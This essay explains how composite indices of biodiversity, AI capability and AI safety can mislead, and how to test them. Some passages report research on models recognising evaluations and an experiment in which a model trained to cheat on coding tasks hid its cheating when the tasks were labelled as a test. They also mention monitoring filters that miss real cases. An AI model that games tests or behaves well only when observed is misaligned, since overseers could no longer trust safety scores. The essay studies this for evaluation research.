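Filters between the monitor and the reviewers also affect the count. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real cases. If the filter discards the same share of real cases every month, the count is too low but its trend is right. If the company adjusts the filter, the count can jump without any change in the models' behaviour.

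### Harm that nobody records

Missing data can bias the trend in the Living Planet Index (LPI) in either direction. *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes* (Toszogyova et al.) says that many regions severely transformed by people were "almost certainly not sampled", so the index may miss the worst declines. But biologists also tend to monitor species they are worried about, which may make the average decline look worse than it is.

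Suppose a species lives in 100 forests. Its population falls by 90% in 20 of them and stays level in the other 80, so the geometric mean over all 100 falls by 37%:

| Forests that biologists monitor | Fall in the index |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 37% |
| Only the 80 undamaged ones | 0% |
| The 20 damaged ones and 20 undamaged ones | 68% |

The same team first asked whether the LPI declined because of its global coverage. Standardized surveys, such as the one of breeding birds across most of North America, had found rises and falls roughly in balance, but these surveys exist mainly in the northern hemisphere. The team expected worse trends elsewhere, but found that rising and falling populations were about equally common in every region it checked. That result covers only the direction of each change and only monitored places, so it can't show what happened in unmonitored ones.

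Incident databases have similar gaps because news coverage favours striking cases, such as fake celebrity videos, in rich, English-speaking countries. Someone denied a loan by a faulty algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was involved. If both kinds of harm were growing, the count would probably show only the first.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because companies may check different shares of their AI agents' work. Suppose one company checks all of it and reports 50 incidents, while another checks a random 1% and reports two. The second company probably had around 200 incidents in total. A third company that checks nothing would report zero and appear the safest.

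Low coverage doesn't bias a trend if the coverage stays constant. A database that records 5% of incidents every year still shows the correct percentage growth. But coverage rarely stays constant when a subject becomes much better known, as AI has since 2022.

### Scorecards that average expert grades

Other indices grade companies on how they manage risk. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute gathers evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies, and outside experts assign the grades.

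The experts give each company a letter grade in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute converts the letters into points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them. The table compares the first three editions:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 |
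| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

All three companies' grades rose over the year. The companies may have become more careful, but the indicators also changed between editions, and a change of graders can raise grades too. If three of eight graders were replaced by people who were a full grade more lenient, every company would gain 0.375 points, which is more than the step from a C to a C+. The order of the companies wouldn't change, so a ranking within one edition is more trustworthy than a trend across editions.

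To measure the trend properly, the same experts would have to grade the old and new evidence on the same indicators, preferably without knowing which was which.

The overall grade is a plain average, so it can hide a serious weakness in one domain. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. Anyone who thinks this domain matters most would learn more from its grade than from the overall one.

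Scorecards also tend to measure what companies disclose. A company that publishes a detailed account of its failures gives graders more to criticize than one that publishes little. Grades for information sharing partly offset this, though a company can earn high ones by writing good documents about poor practices.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Researchers can instead test the models themselves with safety benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model is truthful, fair, hard to misuse or safe in some other way. Rising scores on these benchmarks do not necessarily mean that AI is getting safer.

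In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score by combining its results on ordinary capability benchmarks, then checked how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Among chat models, the correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A model that knows more facts and reads questions more carefully will do better on both, even if its developer has done no work on safety. Several tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) correlated much less with capability.

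The relationship was reversed on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because more capable models know more dangerous facts. An index that averaged all these benchmarks could therefore rise or fall as models became more capable, depending on how many of each kind it included.

The choice of score matters as well as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. One common measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Here are two perfectly calibrated models:

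| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model A: always 60% sure, right 60% of the time | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 |
| Model B: always 90% sure, right 90% of the time | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |

Model B has a much better Brier score only because it answers more questions correctly. A measure that compares stated confidence with actual accuracy would give both models a perfect score. Ren and colleagues found the same contrast in real models, where the Brier score correlated closely with capability but a purer measure of calibration did not.

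A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues objected to research that presents such gains as progress in safety when the gains would have come anyway. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and developers' safety training may account for some of that. Newer models also tend to have had more compute and more safety training, so part of the correlation may reflect release dates.

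Later work has found that models can often recognize a test, a more troubling link between capability and safety scores. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its safety score will overstate how safely it behaves in real use.

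In an Anthropic experiment that Mowshowitz describes, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to maximize its reward by any means, including cheating. As expected, it then cheated more on a set of coding tasks. But when the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated much less, and it often reasoned that this was the behaviour the test was meant to find. Before the training, the same wording hardly changed how often the model cheated.

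The training that made the model worse also made it better at hiding this on the openly labelled test. Researchers built this model deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary models do the same. But it does mean that rising safety scores need support from evidence about behaviour outside tests.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Some dangers have no incidents to count, because a catastrophe may happen only once. Researchers therefore track capability, reasoning that a model can't cause certain kinds of harm until it has the necessary abilities. Globaia's dashboard on AI risks, for example, opens with the ECI and METR's time horizons.

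Anthropic's August 2026 report divides the risk from a given kind of misbehaviour into three parts:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

A capability index mostly reflects how much harm a failure would cause, so it can rise by the same amount whether risk is falling or growing. Suppose a more capable model doubles that harm, while better safeguards cut the unprevented share from 10% to 2%. The risk then falls by 60%. If the safeguards stay the same, the risk doubles, and if the model learns to get around them, it more than doubles.

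Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The objection is fair and helps explain why companies fall back on capability, which they can at least measure roughly.

### From a staff survey to a trend line

In February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests for whether its AI had reached the company's threshold for speeding up AI research had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

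METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate. It criticized the staff survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even 15 "no" answers out of 15 would be compatible with as many as 18% of all staff thinking "yes". METR also objected that the report looked only at full automation, since AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

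Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an updated threshold for automated research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a possible early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived. The danger it has in mind is far larger than a doubling. Mowshowitz quotes a scenario in which AI research accelerates itself and yields the equivalent of a thousand to ten billion times more computing power within a year.

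One of Anthropic's measures of the pace of AI progress was the AECI, on which the Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend. The company believed that AI had not caused this jump, so it did not count it towards the threshold. The index could show that progress was ahead of the trend, but not what had caused it.

Anthropic concluded that it had not yet reached a doubling, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident of this than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company's clearest tests no longer registered capability gains.

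### A model that barely moved the index

A general index can miss the ability that matters for a particular threshold. The August report covers an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. On the AECI it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of progress. But it did much better on CoBench, a test built from problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, in which the model has to find the cause:

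| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level that Anthropic thinks would mean a model could replace its research staff | 85% |

CoBench excludes tasks that Mythos Preview reliably solves, which lowers that model's score, so Mythos 5 is the fairer comparison. The gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2 is 12.5 percentage points, more than a third of the distance from Mythos 5 to the 85% level.

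Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for research without trying to give it a broad range of other skills. If so, the AECI correctly showed that Model 2 was only slightly better overall, but it would have given poor warning of automated research. A test of a single skill also has errors, though, and Mythos 5 scored lower on CoBench than its predecessor, which suggests that the results are fairly noisy.

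Anthropic has since published a more direct measure. It divided its model-building into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each Claude did. According to Globaia, the share of the work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though Claude fully automated none of it. Claude's ratings were identical to staff ratings 59% of the time, while two staff members gave identical ratings only 35% of the time. The monthly rise is much too large for random disagreement to explain, but people may disagree about what "leading" a task means.

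### Why METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the line

METR reviewed the models that Anthropic had by July 15, 2026, and concluded that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. This is consistent with the estimate close to two in Anthropic's private report and with METR's own finding that progress had roughly doubled by October. Much of the other evidence is secret. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers.

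The answer also depends on how to interpret the threshold. As Cotra explains, Anthropic's policy requires only that the pace doubles and that AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. On this reading, a twofold total speed-up is enough if AI is the main reason for it.

A stricter reading requires AI alone to double the pace. If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, as METR roughly guesses, AI alone gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times the old pace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates about 1.7 times, according to Globaia. Anthropic is therefore under the threshold on the stricter reading, though the same evidence puts it over on the looser one.

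Anthropic's position has moved closer to METR's. Cotra reports that the company said in November, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How early the warning is

AI may already have changed research a great deal by the time a capability trend doubles its rate. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. Cotra estimates that if only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

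Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments get no extra computing power:

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 12 in informal polls, but Brinsa notes that METR treated those answers as very loose evidence.

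The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If researchers' work counted for three quarters instead of half, researchers would need to be only 3.4 times as fast, rather than 6.3 times, to speed up methods by a factor of 2.5. Either way, a threshold based on the capability trend is reached well after AI has begun to change how researchers work.

Publication adds a further delay. METR's review appeared on November 5, 113 days after the July date it covers. At METR's estimate of 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's best models would have gained about nine points in that time. The same gain would have taken more than seven months at the earlier rate.

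### When the threshold moves

Like any index, a record of which thresholds a company has crossed can mislead if the definitions change. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to build them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may significantly help people who want to build these weapons but don't meet the new definition. A chart of thresholds crossed would show no change, even though the models might have crossed the threshold under the old definition.

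Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a crossing is harmless, because it was set in advance to prevent later excuses. The argument for revising thresholds is that early definitions were guesses, and a company that could never loosen a rule would avoid setting strict ones. Publishing the result under both the old and new wording would let Anthropic improve the definition without hiding a crossing.

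Ratings can also change in hindsight. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August edition raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that the August edition also changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". When a rating is revised this way, the editions as published show a rise in risk that disappears once the earlier rating is corrected.

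## How to build and test an aggregate trend

The safest way to build an index is to make as many of the choices as possible before seeing the trend, then measure how much the trend depends on them.

The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes ten steps, from defining what to measure to presenting the results. But it mainly covers indices that rank countries, and it leaves change over time for future editions. A trend index needs extra tests because it can show an acceleration that never happened.

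### Start with the decision

"What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured," as the OECD puts it. People who want to know about AI capability need different data depending on their purpose. A government planning safety rules needs a record of the best models over many years, while an employer choosing a model needs results for one kind of work. A company checking whether AI has doubled the pace of its research needs a baseline from before AI contributed much to that research.

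Stating an index's purpose also settles some arguments about which data to include. McRae and colleagues explain that the Living Planet Index is meant to represent as broad a set of vertebrates as possible, so it needs its sparse time series, whereas an index of well-monitored animals might not.

The OECD advises index builders to choose measures that fit what they want to know, rather than whatever is available. The ECI can't fully meet this standard because it mostly combines existing results. Ho and colleagues consider reusing results an advantage because it makes the index very cheap.

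Mixing inputs with outputs is easier to avoid. An innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products can rise when companies spend more but release no more new products. An AI index that added training compute to benchmark scores would have the same fault.

### Write down the rules and keep the details

The LPI's team finds influential populations and species by recalculating the index without each one in turn. A numerical threshold for excluding them, such as a 2% shift in the final value, would make it harder to exclude only the inconvenient ones.

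All the rules should be in one place, preferably as a program that anyone can run. McRae and colleagues acknowledge that their critics may have missed some of the LPI's steps because the descriptions were spread over several publications.

Builders should also publish the individual results behind the index. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to refit the time horizons. They noticed that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks, which nobody could have learned from a table of time horizons.

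Each new edition of a test should keep some of the old tasks. Testers should also run several old models on the new tasks before developers withdraw those models. Withdrawn models were a problem for METR in its January 2026 revision.

The average should appear alongside the median, the range and the share of series that rose, because on its own it can hide differences between series. If a model gains 20 points in coding, 10 in mathematics and none in understanding images, for example, the average gain of 10 matches only the mathematics result. Leung's mixture model goes further by separating extreme changes from the rest.

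Results by domain show where the differences are. The OECD gives an example from the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, on which Finland scored 74 and Japan 70:

| | Overall | Patents | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 74 | 19 | 86 |
| Japan | 70 | 100 | 21 |

The two countries look similar until we see the parts.

### Run the method on data with a known answer

A method that reports an acceleration should first have to show how often it reports one by mistake. The test has three steps:

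1. Create artificial scores for models that improve at a steady pace.
2. Apply the whole method to them, including any search for a breakpoint.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with new random errors, and count the false alarms.

For the LPI, the artificial data would be populations with no trend, as in Buschke's null model. In either case, the artificial data should have the same gaps, noise and correlations as the real data. A simulation that treated eight attempts at one task as independent, for example, would produce too few false alarms.

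The next test is to insert a real change and see how often the method finds it. Suppose an index rises by 12 points a year for 18 months, and we want to know whether the pace doubled over the following 12 months. We compare the two rates using only the scores at the start, the breakpoint and the end. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. This case is simple enough to calculate directly:

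| Estimated ratio that counts as an alarm | False alarms if the pace stays at 12 | Alarms if the pace doubles to 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 11% | 89% |
| 1.75 or more | 5% | 71% |
| 2 or more | 2% | 50% |

The result in the last row arises because random error pushes an estimate below the true value as often as above it. A company that acts only when the estimate reaches 2 will miss half the cases in which the pace has exactly doubled. If missing a doubling is worse than a false alarm, the company should act at a lower estimate.

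Researchers should report both a method's detection time and its false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues' summary for general readers gives the time their method needs to detect a doubling, but not its 38% false alarm rate. They tested only sudden accelerations, and note that real ones might be more gradual.

Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues ran the second kind of test on the LPI. They gave simulated populations three known declines, one linear and two curved, and then deleted between 20% and 95% of the data. The index followed the expected path even with 80% of the data missing. With 95% missing, it still fell, but by less than it should have. They left out the LPI's usual weights for this comparison, so the effect of the weights needs a separate test.

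Simulations can't show whether biologists monitor the wrong places. McRae and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete record of the world's vertebrates to compare with the LPI. A method can therefore pass every test on simulated data and still give the wrong trend for real populations.

### Leave out series, groups and models

Removing one series at a time can miss a problem if two series are nearly the same. Suppose an index is the average of three benchmarks. Two are similar coding tests on which models gain 20 points, and the third is a knowledge test on which they gain 5:

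| Benchmarks included | Average gain |
|---|---|
| All three | 15 |
| Without one coding test | 12.5 |
| Without both coding tests | 5 |

It is therefore worth removing whole groups as well, such as all the benchmarks in one domain or all the models from one developer.

METR's check on its public tasks shows how much one group of tasks can affect a result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. When METR used only the private tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

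Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this type of problem. METR suspects the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a result. Leaving out a group of tasks can show which scores to check, but not whether they are misleading.

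The same approach works for trends. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared trend curves and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of leave-one-out tests. Epoch AI calls the procedure approximate, but it prevents a curve from winning because of one lucky model.

### Vary the choices together

The OECD recommends both uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the result varies when the uncertain choices vary, and sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each choice contributes to that variation. Testing one choice at a time can make a result look more secure than it is.

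METR's March 2026 analysis lists several changes that could lower Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. A different curve could lower it by up to 35%, and using only private tasks lowers it by 40%. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower it by about 30%. Each change alone leaves the horizon above 7 hours, well within the 95% interval that Cotra reports, which starts at 5.3 hours. But if the effects multiply, all three together give:

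12 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 3.3 hours

This is below the interval. The effects may overlap, which would make the combined fall smaller. The only way to find out is to refit the data with all three changes at once.

### An invented example with eight answers

Suppose a company announces that AI progress has doubled in pace. The company, its index and all the numbers in this example are invented. The index combines coding and general knowledge, and the best models had these scores:

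| Date | Coding | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 100 | 100 |
| July 2024 | 103 | 101 |
| January 2025 | 108 | 106 |
| July 2025 | 115 | 109 |
| July 2026 | 139 | 119 |

The company starts in January 2024, puts the breakpoint at July 2025 and gives coding 75% of the weight. Its index is 100 at the start, 113.5 at the breakpoint and 134 at the end. The index rises 9 points a year before the breakpoint (13.5 / 1.5) and 20.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 2.3.

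Someone else could have started in July 2024, put the breakpoint at January 2025 or weighted the two subjects equally. Three choices with two options each give eight combinations:

| Start | Breakpoint | Weight on coding | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | January 2025 | 50% | 7.0 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
| January 2024 | January 2025 | 75% | 7.5 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| January 2024 | July 2025 | 50% | 8.0 | 17.0 | 2.1 |
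| January 2024 | July 2025 | 75% | 9.0 | 20.5 | 2.3 |
| July 2024 | January 2025 | 50% | 10.0 | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| July 2024 | January 2025 | 75% | 10.0 | 17.7 | 1.8 |
| July 2024 | July 2025 | 50% | 10.0 | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| July 2024 | July 2025 | 75% | 11.0 | 20.5 | 1.9 |

The measured pace rose in every row, so the acceleration doesn't depend on any of these choices. Whether it doubled depends only on the starting date. The ratio is above 2 in all four rows that start in January 2024 and below 2 in the four that start in July. Moving the start to July lowers the average ratio from 2.2 to 1.7. Switching to equal weights lowers it from 2.1 to 1.8, and moving the breakpoint hardly changes it.

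The starting date matters because the index barely rose in the first half of 2024. The pace of progress has doubled if those six months were normal, but not if they were an unusual lull. Information about what developers were doing in early 2024 might settle which it was, but more calculations with the same scores won't.

Having half the ratios above 2 does not imply a 50% chance of a doubling, because the eight results all use the same scores and nobody drew the choices at random. Adding more combinations that start in January would raise the share of ratios above 2 without adding evidence.

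The table also leaves out random error. If each index score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the increase of 11.5 points a year in the company's version has a standard error of 4.1, so random error is unlikely to explain it. In the version with the lowest ratio, the increase is only 4.7 points a year with a standard error of 6.8, so that version on its own is weak evidence of any acceleration.

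The choice of dates affects the false alarm rate too. If progress had been steady at 12 points a year, the company's dates would falsely show a doubling 2% of the time. Measuring the earlier rate from July 2024 to January 2025 would raise that to 17%, because the period is so short. Someone who tried all four pairs of dates and reported only the highest ratio would have a false alarm rate between 17% and 28%.

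The company could fairly announce that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4, depending on the method, and that this estimate depends mostly on how the analysis treats the data from early 2024.

A fourth choice, such as the curve that converts benchmark scores into capability, would double the number of combinations to 16. Ten choices would give 1,024, and researchers can then test a random sample of them. The OECD describes drawing 10,000 sets of random weights and recalculating the index with each. Researchers still need to choose the options carefully, because unreasonable ones can make a solid result look uncertain.

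### What the three teams already do

Epoch AI's April 2026 study comes closest to varying choices together, with 128 fits across four measures, four versions of the data and eight curves. But it took the ECI scores as given, so it did not vary the benchmarks in the index or the link function.

Epoch AI also checks each fit of the ECI by running the calculation four times and requiring the runs to agree. Agreement shows that the software has found the answer implied by the statistical model, but not that the model's assumptions are right.

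METR has examined many separate choices. For example, it tested how well 11 other methods of fitting the success curve predicted results for task families left out of the fit. A simpler version of its own formula, in which success falls equally steeply with task length for every model, did best. Outside METR, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. METR's newest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes robustness checks and introduces another measure, the MCI.

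The LPI's team has tested how the starting year affects the trend. In the 2024 data, the average yearly decline was 2.5% from 1970, 2.7% from 1980, 2.8% from 1990 and 2.5% from 2000. The starting year therefore has little effect on how fast the LPI declines, but it can have a large effect on an AI trend with only a few years of data.

Tests on one version of an index may not apply to another. McRae and colleagues note that the treatment of zeros made almost no difference to a Canadian version of the LPI, although it has a large effect on the global one. The main tests so far are:

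| | ECI | METR's time horizons | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | Benchmark scores | Results for each task | Most animal counts |
| Simulated data | Steady and accelerating progress, with the 2025 method | Extra noise in human times | Stable and declining populations |
| Left out in turn | Models | Task families | Populations and species |
| Choices varied | Data preparation and trend curve, together | Success curve, public tasks and noise, separately | Baseline separately; zeros, sparse series and the cap in some combinations |
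| Results by group | Mathematics and software | Other kinds of task, in separate studies | Regions and habitats |

The biggest gap is the lack of a test that covers the whole process, from the original scores or counts to the headline claim. For the ECI, such a test would simulate benchmark scores with the current pattern of missing results, fit the Bayesian model, select the record-setters and measure the trend. For the LPI, it would include the species weights.

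### What good practice costs

Keeping test questions secret makes them harder to train on, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Publishing only the topics still carries some risk. *How to game the METR plot* argues that public topics make it easy for a developer to improve its models' time horizon, sometimes without meaning to. A reasonable compromise is to publish each result under a code number and let an independent reviewer see the questions.

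When a company insists on secrecy, the evaluator can at least show what evidence is being withheld. In its review of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the secret evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. If a model's true success rate is 50%, chance in the selection of those 14 tasks can easily move the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many tasks, or 56.

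This takes more work as tasks get longer. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so adding 42 tasks that each take a working week would require 42 × 4 × 40 = 6,720 hours of skilled work, or more than three years for one person. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of METR's original paper says the team made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

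**Complexity.** Few people will read 128 fits, and a headline has room for one number. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) is a typical example. The line below the headline mentions the substantial uncertainty, but the number is easier to remember. A METR researcher wrote in METR's January 2026 note on limitations that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

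Builders can publish the full set of results for specialists and give everyone else one central figure with a range. The range should reflect differences between reasonable methods as well as random error. In the invented example, "1.5 to 2.4 times as fast" is short enough for a headline.

### One number or several

Some statisticians would stop before the last step, combining the measures, and publish them as a separate panel instead. The OECD calls them non-aggregators. They mainly object that any choice of weights is arbitrary. Aggregators reply that a summary can capture something real, and that a single figure attracts journalists' and policymakers' attention.

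A panel is most justified when a gain in one area can't make up for a loss in another. If a model becomes better at refusing to help with weapons but worse at obeying its operators, we can't tell from any average of the two scores whether it is safe to release. The OECD makes the same point about economic growth and environmental damage, and warns that both arithmetic and geometric means let one offset the other.

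A panel can also show what a single line hides. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's chance of success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together, so readers can easily see that tasks of these two lengths are similarly difficult. But they concede that exponential growth is harder to see in this plot than in METR's.

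METR is already moving towards a panel of separate measures. If Kinniment and colleagues had combined the judgement tasks in their November update with the coding tasks in a single score, they would have hidden the contrast between the two.

However, a panel gives people more chances to pick the result they like. If ten independent measures each have a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show an acceleration when nothing has changed. Readers also tend to combine the measures in their heads, using weights that nobody can inspect. And most panels still contain composites, since even one time horizon summarizes results on more than 200 tasks.

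A single number also makes forecasts easier to check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be 40 hours or less. By early March, the record was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. A prediction that AI would improve "on most measures" would have been much harder to get wrong.

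The OECD still publishes composite indices, although it says users often misinterpret them because they can't see how they were made. Publishing them seems sensible for AI too. A single index is useful for following progress over many years, as long as the separate results appear beside it. Those results are necessary for deciding whether a model is safe to release or whether research has accelerated too much.

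To limit false alarms from a panel, a company can say in advance which measures will count and how many must agree. Suppose it chooses three measures, each with a 10% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real acceleration. Requiring two of the three to agree lowers the false alarm rate to 3% and raises the chance of detection to 90%. But this works only if the measures' errors are independent, so at least one of the three should test something other than programming and mathematics.
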